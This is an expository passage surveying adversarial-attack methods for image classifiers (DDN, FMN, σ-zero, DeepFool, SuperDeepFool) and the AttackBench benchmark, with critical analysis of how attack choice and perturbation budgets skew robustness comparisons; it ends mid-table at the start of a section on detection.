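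In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared several of these attacks on 29 highly ranked RobustBench networks. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) was published before SDM and has the same objective, P_r − P_y. It has the same two phases as MD but uses probabilities instead of logits. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the networks, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

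| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, MIFPE | MD | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet variant (CIFAR-10) | 73.98% | 71.25% | 71.14% | 71.10% | 71.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 48.19% | 43.03% | 42.86% | 42.83% | 42.68% |
| Swin-L (ImageNet) | 59.47% | 57.58% | 57.42% | 57.35% | 57.26% |
| Mixture of classifiers (ImageNet) | 67.55% | 62.53% | 58.69% | 58.65% | 58.31% |

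On the first three networks, replacing cross-entropy lowers measured accuracy by two to five points, but the newer attacks differ from one another and from AutoAttack by less than half a point. On the mixture of classifiers, a less common design, MIFPE overstates accuracy by at least four points.

PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time and came within 0.4 points of its result on all 29 networks. Combined with a targeted Auto-PGD attack, it reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on every network, but only by 0.02 to 0.15 points. Xie and colleagues also pooled 17 attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. This gave accuracies below AutoAttack's by at most 0.18 points on nine networks and by 0.99 points on the tenth, another mixture of classifiers. For well-trained networks of ordinary design, the new losses mainly save computation. They correct large errors only where a tester would otherwise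 have relied on PGD with cross-entropy.

Most of these figures come from researchers testing their own attacks. Xie and colleagues' results for MIFPE are an exception, although the team was promoting a competing attack. Their results for MD are less independent because two of them had helped create it. Liu and colleagues did not compare SDM with PMA, so it is unclear whether SDM's extra stages improve on the simpler attack.

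Researchers with no attack of their own to promote have also run into the weakness of cross-entropy. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, even after extensive tuning, could not reduce one transformer's accuracy to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255, which allows an attacker to replace the image completely. The researchers therefore switched to a margin loss.

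## AttackBench: a hundred attack implementations under one budget

Researchers who propose a new attack usually choose the networks, rival attacks and amount of computation for their own comparisons, so results from different papers are hard to combine into a ranking. *AttackBench* ran 20 attacks under common rules. Because public code libraries contain their own versions of many of these attacks, the benchmark tested 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original developers.

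### The rules

AttackBench allows each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. A typical step uses one of each, which allows 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and enforces the limit, so the attack's code doesn't have to change. Once the limit is reached, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so further steps achieve nothing. AttackBench also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, rather than the last one.

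Minimum-norm attacks fit these rules directly, but fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need a search over perturbation budgets. Under ℓ∞ the search starts at 1/255, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success. Once it has both a failure and a success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked. If PGD needs at least 5.2/255 to fool the network on some image, the search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.125 and 5.1875, and reports 5.25/255. These ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets 200, enough for about 100 steps.

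AttackBench kept every attack's default settings, with one main exception. It shortened the search in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which normally takes far more steps than the limit allows.

AttackBench used five CIFAR-10 networks: an undefended one, one trained for verification, two with forms of adversarial training, and one using the k-winners-take-all defence, whose outputs change in jumps. The four ImageNet networks were an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones. Only 35 implementations ran on ImageNet, because the team left out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

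### The optimality score

The score compares an attack's curve of accuracy against perturbation budget with a reference curve, which uses the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image.

score = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the reference curve)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference accuracy reaches zero. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, or 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0.

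Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the attacks find these distances, in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance found by any attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Distance found by the attack under test | 1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6 |

The reference accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 1, then 75%, 50% and 25%, and reaches zero at ε₀ = 4. The area under its curve is 2.5, and the area under the tested attack's curve, up to the same limit, is 2.65. The score is (4 − 2.65)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.90.

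An attack can score 90% and still be far off at a particular budget. In the example, the attack leaves 75% accuracy at 2/255, while the reference leaves 50%. The score also depends on the hardest image. If a fifth image has a distance of 20, and the tested attack finds that distance, ε₀ rises from 4 to 20 and the score rises to 96%, although the attack did no better on the other four. A gap of a few points between high scores may therefore matter more than it appears to.

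The final ranking uses the average score over all networks, separately for each norm and dataset.

### Old and new attacks under ℓ∞

The table gives average scores under ℓ∞, using the best implementation of each attack. The CIFAR-10 figure for FMN is an average of the scores for each network in an extended version of *AttackBench*.

| Attack | Year | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 2020 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
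| Auto-PGD | 2020 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 2016 | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| PGD | 2017 | 93.2 | – |
| PDPGD | 2021 | 90.8 | 98.2 |
| FMN | 2021 | 90.4 | 98.2 |
| FGSM | 2014 | 62.9 | – |
| DeepFool | 2015 | 46.8 | – |

The basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, scored within three points of the best attack on CIFAR-10 and within 1.2 on ImageNet. Most of its deficit on CIFAR-10 came from the k-winners-take-all network, where it scored 83.5 and Auto-PGD scored 93.2. On the other four networks, it was about one point behind Auto-PGD on average.

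FGSM and DeepFool did much worse, and both used little of the available computation. FGSM computed 20 gradients per image. DeepFool, which uses a linear approximation to step toward the nearest decision boundary and stops once the image is misclassified, averaged 128. Its score ranged from 0.9 on k-winners-take-all to 79.5 on the network trained for verification.

### The leaders under other norms

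Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation do better under the other three norms. The table gives the two highest scores in each case.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 | FMN, 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 90.9 | Auto-PGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | Auto-PGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 98.1 |

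DDN, FMN, PDPGD and σ-zero avoid the most computationally intensive part of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the search for a constant c that balances perturbation size against the loss. The best c varies greatly from image to image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST.

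**DDN.** Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), removes the constant by choosing the perturbation's direction and its length separately. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to a fixed length and add it to δ.
2. Multiply the allowed length ε by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the network, and by 1 + γ if it does not.
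3. Stretch or shrink δ to have exactly the length ε, then clip the pixel values.

Scaling the gradient keeps the steps the same length even though the slope of cross-entropy changes greatly along the way. In the earlier two-pixel example, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.2. With γ = 0.05 and a current length of 0.21, the attack shrinks the perturbation to 0.1995, which is too short, then lengthens it to 0.2095, which is long enough. The next two lengths are 0.1990 and 0.2090. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by 1 − γ², reducing it by 0.25%.

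On ImageNet, DDN took less than ten minutes to attack 1,000 images, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and found slightly larger perturbations.

**FMN.** Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended this idea to all four norms. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) uses the margin instead of cross-entropy. Until it has found an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from a linear approximation:

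ε = ‖δ‖ + margin / ‖gradient of the margin‖

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the one that measures the perturbation: ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations, ℓ1 for ℓ∞ and ℓ∞ for ℓ1. In the two-pixel example, the margin is 1 and the slopes have sizes 3 and 4, so the first estimate is 1/5 = 0.2 under ℓ2, 1/7 ≈ 0.143 under ℓ∞ and 1/4 = 0.25 under ℓ1. These estimates are exact because the classifier is linear. On a real network, such estimates only bring the search near the boundary sooner.

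After its first success, FMN grows and shrinks ε as DDN does, but γ decreases during the run, so the swings across the boundary get smaller. FMN also projects δ onto the ε-ball instead of always rescaling it to length ε. Pintor and colleagues say that constantly rescaling δ hinders the search under norms that favour few changes. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and removes the rest.

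**PDPGD.** The attack that Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, proposed keeps a weight like c but adjusts it while the attack runs. They describe the search as a game between two players over the quantity

‖δ‖ + λ · (penalty for a correct answer)

One player changes δ to make the total small, and the other changes λ to make it large, which puts more weight on the penalty as long as the classifier is right. To compute the gradient, the attack replaces the yes-or-no penalty with log(1 + e^margin). Both players move at every step, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack finishes its search over δ before it tries another c.

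ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 are not smooth, so for these norms PDPGD adds a proximal step, which reduces the norm directly instead of following its gradient. For ℓ1, the standard proximal step moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller entry to exactly zero. With an amount of 0.02, a change of 0.10 becomes 0.08 and a change of 0.01 disappears. This suits ℓ1, where PDPGD came first on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it finished 0.7 points behind Auto-PGD in about a third of the time. Under ℓ0 it scored only 39.3 on CIFAR-10.

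**σ-zero.** Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, explain PDPGD's weakness under ℓ0. It replaces ℓ0 with relaxations that don't set the smallest changes exactly to zero, and ℓ0 counts a tiny change as much as a large one. Their own attack also uses a smooth substitute for ℓ0:

ℓ̂₀(δ) = sum over all values i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the total approximates the number of large changes and has a usable gradient. The attack divides this total by the number of values in the image, adds a loss that is at least 1 while the classifier is right and 0 once it is wrong, and minimises the result. The two terms need no constant to balance them, because the first term mainly matters after the attack has succeeded.

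The smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes in place, so after each step σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the network and falls while it does not. Without this zeroing, the median perturbation on one CIFAR-10 network altered more than 3,000 of the 3,072 values, compared with 32 for the full attack.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with FMN and with the Brendel–Bethge attack, which they started from an image the network already misclassified. The table gives the median number of changed colour values, with the average time per image in brackets.

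| Network | FMN | Brendel–Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | 26 (0.6 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 11 (0.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ1 robustness | 52 (0.2 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 32 (0.4 s) |
| ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues | 25 (2.0 s) | 14 (205 s) | 13 (2.8 s) |
| ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues | 58 (4.3 s) | 31 (178 s) | 23 (5.7 s) |

σ-zero is about as fast as FMN and finds smaller perturbations than either rival. Its lead over Brendel–Bethge is small on two of the four networks, where the main gain is speed. It also beat fixed-budget ℓ0 attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. Sparse-PGD, an attack from 2024, did slightly better in the other one.

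The age of an attack therefore matters much more under ℓ0 than under ℓ∞. A version of PGD adapted to ℓ0 in 2019 scored 66.7 on CIFAR-10 and 39.2 on ImageNet, far behind σ-zero. Under ℓ∞, iterative attacks from 2016 and 2017 come close to the best result when run with many steps and a search over budgets. PGD's signed step suits ℓ∞ because it moves every pixel value as far as the step size allows. Under ℓ0, an attack also has to select which few values to change, and a small gradient step does little to identify them.

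### Same attack, different code

Two implementations of one attack can differ more than two attacks invented years apart.

| Attack | Norm and dataset | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0 | original code, 39.1 |
| Auto-PGD | ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9 | original code, 36.2 |
| Auto-PGD | ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | original code, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 |
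| Basic iterative method | ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |

(AdvLib, Foolbox and ART are attack libraries. The Foolbox figure is an average of the scores for the five networks.)

The AttackBench team point to the loss as the reason for the ImageNet gap. The original code uses cross-entropy by default, and AdvLib uses the DLR loss from AutoAttack. This is probably not the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the original code scored 97.5, slightly more than AdvLib's version. In other researchers' tests on ImageNet, replacing cross-entropy usually lowered measured accuracy by a few points, which seems too little to explain a 58-point gap in the score. Running the same code with both losses would settle the question, but the team did not report doing this.

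The cause of ART's low ℓ1 score is clearer. Its version of Auto-PGD makes five random starts by default, while the other two make one. The extra starts use up the 2,000 passes before the search has tried smaller perturbation budgets. With a higher limit, a tester might not notice any weakness. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack also waste passes by computing the gradients of two logits separately, when one backward pass would give the gradient of their difference.

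The team also found bugs. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if any image in a batch is still correctly classified after initialisation. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during the projection, and one library's DeepFool fails on certain labels. An unsuitable default is harder to notice than a crash, because the attack still runs and the network looks more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a follow-up from most of the same team, advises testers to check library code before relying on it.

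### What the best attacks have in common

Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient or project it, so its size doesn't determine how far the attack moves. This helps on networks whose gradients are very small but still point in a useful direction. The attacks in first place all start with large steps and reduce them, either on a schedule or when progress stalls. Few of the top attacks use momentum or the Adam optimiser.

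These are patterns among successful attacks, and the benchmark did not test the features by adding or removing them one at a time. The basic iterative method, which in its original form uses a fixed step size, still came third under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, so a decreasing step size is useful but not necessary.

### How far to trust the ranking

With only five CIFAR-10 networks, one unusual network can determine an attack's rank. Under ℓ∞, AdvLib's version of FAB scored at least 96.6 on four of them but only 0.6 on the fifth, k-winners-take-all. It fooled that network on almost every image, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. Its average score is about 78, so a tester who reads only the overall ranking would miss a very good attack for networks with usable gradients.

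Default settings distort the ranking too. The Brendel–Bethge attack is among the worst in AttackBench, with a score of 32 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, because it often fails to find a misclassified image to start from. When Cinà and colleagues supplied a starting image, the attack nearly matched σ-zero on some networks. Tramèr and colleagues needed the Brendel–Bethge attack to break Pang and colleagues' defence completely.

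Some of the lowest scores look wrong. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, one library's Auto-PGD made a single forward pass and no backward passes, and its 5.2% success rate is what the network's ordinary mistakes would produce. It should score about 0 by the formula, but the extended version lists 66.

The reference curve is only the best result of the attacks tested, so an attack could score 100% without finding the true minimum. In the four-image example, if a new attack lowers the first distance from 1 to 0.5, the old attack's score falls from 90% to 83% even though its own results haven't changed. No attack in the benchmark reached 100%, so even the leaders missed smaller perturbations that others found. AttackBench recommends combining attacks for this reason.

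The team also had a stake in the outcome, since its members helped create σ-zero, FMN and DDN, and two of them wrote AdvLib. However, the code is public, and attacks by other researchers came first under ℓ∞ on both datasets.

The benchmark can add an attack without rerunning the old ones, but its published results have not grown. In September 2025, the project page by Cinà, Rony and Pintor still listed 20 attacks and 102 implementations, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* gave the same number of implementations that December. The 20 attacks do not include MIFPE, the margin decomposition attack, PMA or SDM, so AttackBench has not yet compared these newer losses with the older attacks.

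## Does pooling make a network more robust? DeepFool against SuperDeepFool

An inaccurate attack can mislead researchers about how to design a network. DeepFool scored only 46.8 out of 100 in AttackBench under ℓ∞, but researchers still use it to compare networks. When measured with DeepFool, the typical distance from an image to a ResNet-18's decision boundary more than doubles with the addition of a common component called max-pooling. When measured with SuperDeepFool, a corrected version of the attack, the distance increases by about a third.

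### How DeepFool works

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted a fast way to estimate the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. If the margin m were a linear function of the image, the boundary would be flat and the shortest route to it would follow the gradient:

δ = −m(x) · ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂²

The length of this step is the margin divided by the length of the gradient. A real network's margin is not linear, so DeepFool takes the step, recomputes the margin and its gradient at the new point, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, the attack finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%.

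With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class and steps towards the nearest. Suppose one class's logit is 2 below the top logit and another's is 1 below. If the first gap has a gradient of length 10 and the second has a gradient of length 2, the estimated distances are 0.2 and 0.5. The attack therefore steps towards the first class, although its logit is lower.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took about a second per image, and L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool might not find the smallest perturbation, but believed its results were good approximations of it.

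They also warned that an inaccurate attack can mislead researchers about robustness. They trained a network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness during this training with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM overstated the effect of the training and did not detect a loss of robustness after the first extra epoch. Eight years later, *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) made much the same criticism of DeepFool.

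### Two properties of the smallest perturbation

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary, because if it went any further, a shorter one would also work. If the boundary is smooth at that point, the perturbation is also perpendicular to it. A sphere growing around the original image first touches the boundary there, so the boundary is tangent to the sphere and perpendicular to its radius, which is the perturbation. A perturbation needs both properties to be the smallest, but they don't guarantee it, because another part of the boundary may be closer.

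Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool for both. First they shortened its perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by various factors and checked how many still fooled a ResNet-18. If a perturbation is the smallest that fools the network, any shortening should make it fail. But the success rate dropped sharply only when the perturbations were cut to about 90% of their original length. DeepFool deliberately extends its perturbations by 2%, which explains only a small part of this excess. It also stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may lie well beyond the boundary.

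The second test measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary would give a cosine of 1.

| Attack | LeNet | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

DeepFool's perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the boundary on LeNet, a small early network, but about 82 degrees off perpendicular on the ResNet-18. SuperDeepFool's were closer, at about 44 degrees.

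Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues separated the two faults by adding a line search, which shortens each finished perturbation until it ends on the boundary but leaves its direction unchanged. On an ordinary WideResNet, the line search reduced DeepFool's distance from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool with the same line search reached 0.09. Most of DeepFool's excess distance on this network therefore came from the wrong direction. On one adversarially trained network, the line search reduced DeepFool's distance from 1.36 to 1.13, and SuperDeepFool reached 1.04, so most of the excess came from overshooting the boundary.

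### The added projection

SuperDeepFool corrects the direction as follows:

1. Run DeepFool until the classifier's answer changes.
2. At that point, compute w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the original class's logit. Near the boundary, w is approximately its normal.
3. Take the total perturbation from the original image, r, and keep only the part that lies along w: r ← (r · w / ‖w‖₂²) · w
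4. If the classifier has returned to its original answer, repeat from the new point.

A two-pixel image with a curved boundary shows how the two attacks differ. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose the margin is

m(a, b) = 1 − a − ab

At the original image, the margin is 1, and its slopes are −1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. DeepFool therefore increases only the first pixel. An increase of 1 brings the image exactly to the boundary, and the 2% extension lengthens the perturbation to 1.02. The classifier now mislabels the image, so the attack stops.

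But at (1, 0) both slopes are −1, so the normal is at 45 degrees to the perturbation. SuperDeepFool's projection moves the perturbation to (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71. The margin there is 0.25 and the classifier is right again, so DeepFool takes another step. The slopes are now −1.5 and −0.5, and the step adds 0.15 to the first change and 0.05 to the second. At (0.65, 0.55) the classifier is wrong and the perturbation's length is 0.85. One more projection and step reduce the length to 0.82, which matches the true minimum to two decimal places.

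Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ways of alternating the two operations. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median distance was 0.15 with plain DeepFool, 0.13 when they projected after every DeepFool step, and 0.10 when they projected only after DeepFool had crossed the boundary. They speculate that projecting too often undoes DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

The extra computation is modest. On an ordinary WideResNet for CIFAR-10, SuperDeepFool used 25 gradient computations per image and found a median distance of 0.09, while DeepFool used 14 and found 0.26. ALMA, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs, had a median of 0.10, and Carlini–Wagner had 0.12. But SuperDeepFool did not always find the smallest perturbations. On an MNIST network trained for verification, its median was 1.37 after 52 gradients, compared with 1.26 for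 ALMA after 1,000 gradients and 5.31 for DeepFool.

### The pooling experiment

Pooling layers shrink the grid of numbers that a network computes from an image. Max-pooling replaces each small block, often 2 × 2, with its largest value, while ℓ2-pooling replaces it with the Euclidean length of its values. Designers now use pooling layers less than they once did. Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022) note in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* that early image classifiers had several max-pooling layers, while many modern ResNets have only one.

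Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether pooling affects robustness by training a ResNet-18 and a MobileNet, a compact design for small devices, with and without it. They trained the networks until the training loss reached zero, then measured the median ℓ2 distance with six minimum-norm attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-18, no pooling | ResNet-18, max-pooling | Increase | MobileNet, no pooling | MobileNet, max-pooling | Increase |
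|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 125% | 0.51 | 0.95 | 86% |
| DDN | 0.16 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 23% |
| FMN | 0.18 | 0.27 | 50% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.18 | 0.25 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 18% |
| ALMA | 0.19 | 0.23 | 21% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.16 | 0.21 | 31% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 15% |

Every attack found a larger distance with max-pooling, and ℓ2-pooling gave similar results. The attacks gave different estimates of the increase because their errors differ between the two networks. DeepFool's median distance for the ResNet-18 was at least 2.5 times too large without pooling and at least 4.3 times too large with it. If both medians had been too large by the same factor, the percentage increase would have been right.

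A small increase does not prove that an attack is accurate either. ALMA has the smallest increase on the ResNet-18, partly because it overstated the distance for the network without pooling. It found 0.19, while SuperDeepFool and DDN found 0.16. The best evidence for each network is the smallest median that any attack found, which is 0.16 without pooling and 0.21 with it. Both are upper bounds, so the true increase could be larger or smaller than the 31% they imply. Rounding the medians to two decimals alone means that SuperDeepFool's increase could be anywhere from 24% to 39%.

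Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that max-pooling has an effect of up to 50% for DeepFool, up to 9% for DDN and FMN, and 4% for ALMA and SuperDeepFool. These percentages appear to be differences in distance, such as 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, rather than relative changes. The researchers cite the 4% as evidence that the two strongest attacks are consistent across the networks. In relative terms, the increases for those two attacks are 21% and 31%, which are far below DeepFool's 125% but still show a real difference between the networks.

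It is unclear why pooling makes DeepFool's estimate worse. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the networks' curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from point to point. Relative to the size of the gradient, it averaged 14.9 with max-pooling and 22.8 without. DeepFool assumes that the network is locally linear, so it should have been more accurate on the network with max-pooling, which was less curved. Max-pooling makes the gradient change abruptly when a different value in a block becomes the largest, and an average might not capture these changes. This could explain the result, but the researchers did not test it.

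Matoba and colleagues had also found that removing max-pooling made CIFAR-10 networks less robust. They suggest that max-pooling helps because a change inside a block affects the output only if it changes the block's largest value. They used only FGSM to attack the networks, so their results are weak evidence about the size of the effect. One of their networks without pooling was about as robust as the original, but it had more than twice as many parameters. Pooling may therefore add some robustness without requiring a larger network.

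### Did PGD mislead?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also use the experiment to criticise fixed-budget attacks. At the usual budget of 8/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% both with and without pooling. A researcher who ran only this test would conclude that pooling makes no difference. They say that PGD misleads researchers about networks' properties in this way. A minimum-norm attack, they say, avoids the problem by measuring a distance for every image.

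Their own results at 2/255 point to a different cause.

| Network | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no pooling | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-18, max-pooling | 28.0% | 17.2% |
| MobileNet, no pooling | 16.8% | 8.7% |
| MobileNet, max-pooling | 31.4% | 21.3% |

With the smaller budget, PGD shows the benefit of pooling. It overstates the accuracy of all four networks by similar amounts, 8 to 11 points, so its estimate of the benefit is close to AutoAttack's. For the ResNet-18, pooling raises accuracy by 18.7 points under PGD and 16.1 under AutoAttack.

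PGD's result at 8/255 was also correct. It found an adversarial example for every image, so no attack could have lowered the accuracy further. The budget was too large to distinguish the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about eight times the median distance that SuperDeepFool found for the ResNet-18 with max-pooling.

Choosing a budget and finding an accurate attack are therefore separate problems. A perfect attack at 8/255 would have shown no difference between the networks, and DeepFool, which needs no budget, exaggerated the difference by a factor of about four.

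Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that testing at several budgets would reveal the effect of pooling, but they think it would take too much computation. A comparison like this one need not take much. Five budgets with 20 PGD steps each take 100 gradient computations per image, which is more than SuperDeepFool's few dozen but only a tenth of what ALMA used on the MNIST network.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, had already used PGD to plot error against ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had the lowest error of five networks at 1/255 (38%), but at 8/255 its error was 92%, higher than that of the three other networks trained for robustness. An ordinary network had an error of 60% at 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255, so testing at 8/255, the usual budget, would not distinguish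 between two ordinary networks of this kind. Risse and colleagues also checked 22 recent conference papers on robustness and found that 12 reported results for only one budget.

Even with a stronger attack, the ranking of defences still depends on the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports that 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places when AutoAttack's budget moved away from RobustBench's standard ℓ2 value. It proposes combining several minimum-norm attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image, which addresses both weak attacks and dependence on a fixed budget.

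Researchers still use the older attacks to compare robustness. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) uses FGSM to compare pooling methods in transformers, and concludes that the choice of method affects robustness. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses DeepFool, with the original 2% extension, to measure the worst-case robustness of image filters, JPEG compression and adversarial training. In both papers, some of the measured differences could come from the attack, as they did in the pooling experiment with DeepFool and SuperDeepFool.

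### Transformers and convolutional networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also compared two broad types of classifier. Convolutional networks, such as the WideResNet, apply small filters across an image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and use self-attention to combine information from all of them. Researchers have disagreed about which type is more robust.

The table gives median ℓ2 distances for a CIFAR-10 transformer, ViT-B-16, and for the ordinary WideResNet.

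| Attack | WideResNet-28-10 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.10 |

They describe the difference of 0.01 found with SuperDeepFool as negligible and conclude that the two types may not differ much in robustness. The difference is small compared with the gap between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, but it is about 11% of the WideResNet's distance, and all seven attacks found a larger distance for the transformer. Comparing one network of each type also can't show whether the design, the training or the size is responsible.

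A controlled 2021 study by Bai and colleagues gives better evidence for the same conclusion. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they compared a transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar capacity, trained with the same recipe. The two were about equally robust under PGD and AutoAttack, though the transformer coped better with unusual images that no attacker had altered. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) explains that early claims for transformers often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained ones with smaller convolutional networks. Matching the networks mattered more here than using a newer attack.

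*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds that vision transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks, though the best convolutional networks can match them. It measures how much a network relies on robust features at different spatial frequencies, rather than the distance to an adversarial example, so its result does not directly conflict with the finding that the two types are equally robust.

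### Limits of SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues designed SuperDeepFool for ℓ2 and tested it only briefly under ℓ∞. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, an adapted version found median ℓ∞ distances of 0.019 and 0.027, compared with 0.024 and 0.035 for FMN. They did not compare the adapted version with Auto-PGD, which led AttackBench's ℓ∞ ranking. A version that aims for a chosen class failed on 1.8% of images, and they could not explain why.

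There is also no proof that SuperDeepFool finds the smallest perturbation, or even a local minimum. Under certain conditions, repeated DeepFool steps reach the boundary. Repeated projections either align the perturbation with the gradient or shrink it to zero. These results cover each operation separately, so they do not guarantee that alternating them works.

SuperDeepFool, like DeepFool, needs informative gradients, so gradient masking can defeat it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that there is no single recipe for adapting a geometric attack to a defence, whereas a tester can often adapt PGD by changing its loss.

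## Are perturbations sparse, spread out or high-frequency?

Researchers also use attacks to study what adversarial perturbations look like, and have described them as sparse, as spread over the whole image and as high-frequency noise. Any of these patterns could come from the network, its training images, the norm that limits the perturbation or the attack itself. FGSM itself spreads its perturbations over most of the image, whatever the network, because its sign step changes every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. PGD's signed steps have a milder version of this effect.

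### A signal in the last principal components

Some early detectors of adversarial examples relied on patterns that their designers believed were general. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in which a set of images varies, from most variation to least. In photographs, the first components are mostly broad patches of light and colour, and the last are fine textures in which natural images hardly differ. They reported that adversarial images have abnormal weight on the last components.

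Their detector divides an image's coefficient on each component by the standard deviation of the training images along that component. It flags the image if the variance of the last few hundred or few thousand scaled coefficients (only 85 for MNIST) is high. The table gives the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random unaltered one, which would be 50% for a useless detector.

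| Dataset | Components used | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
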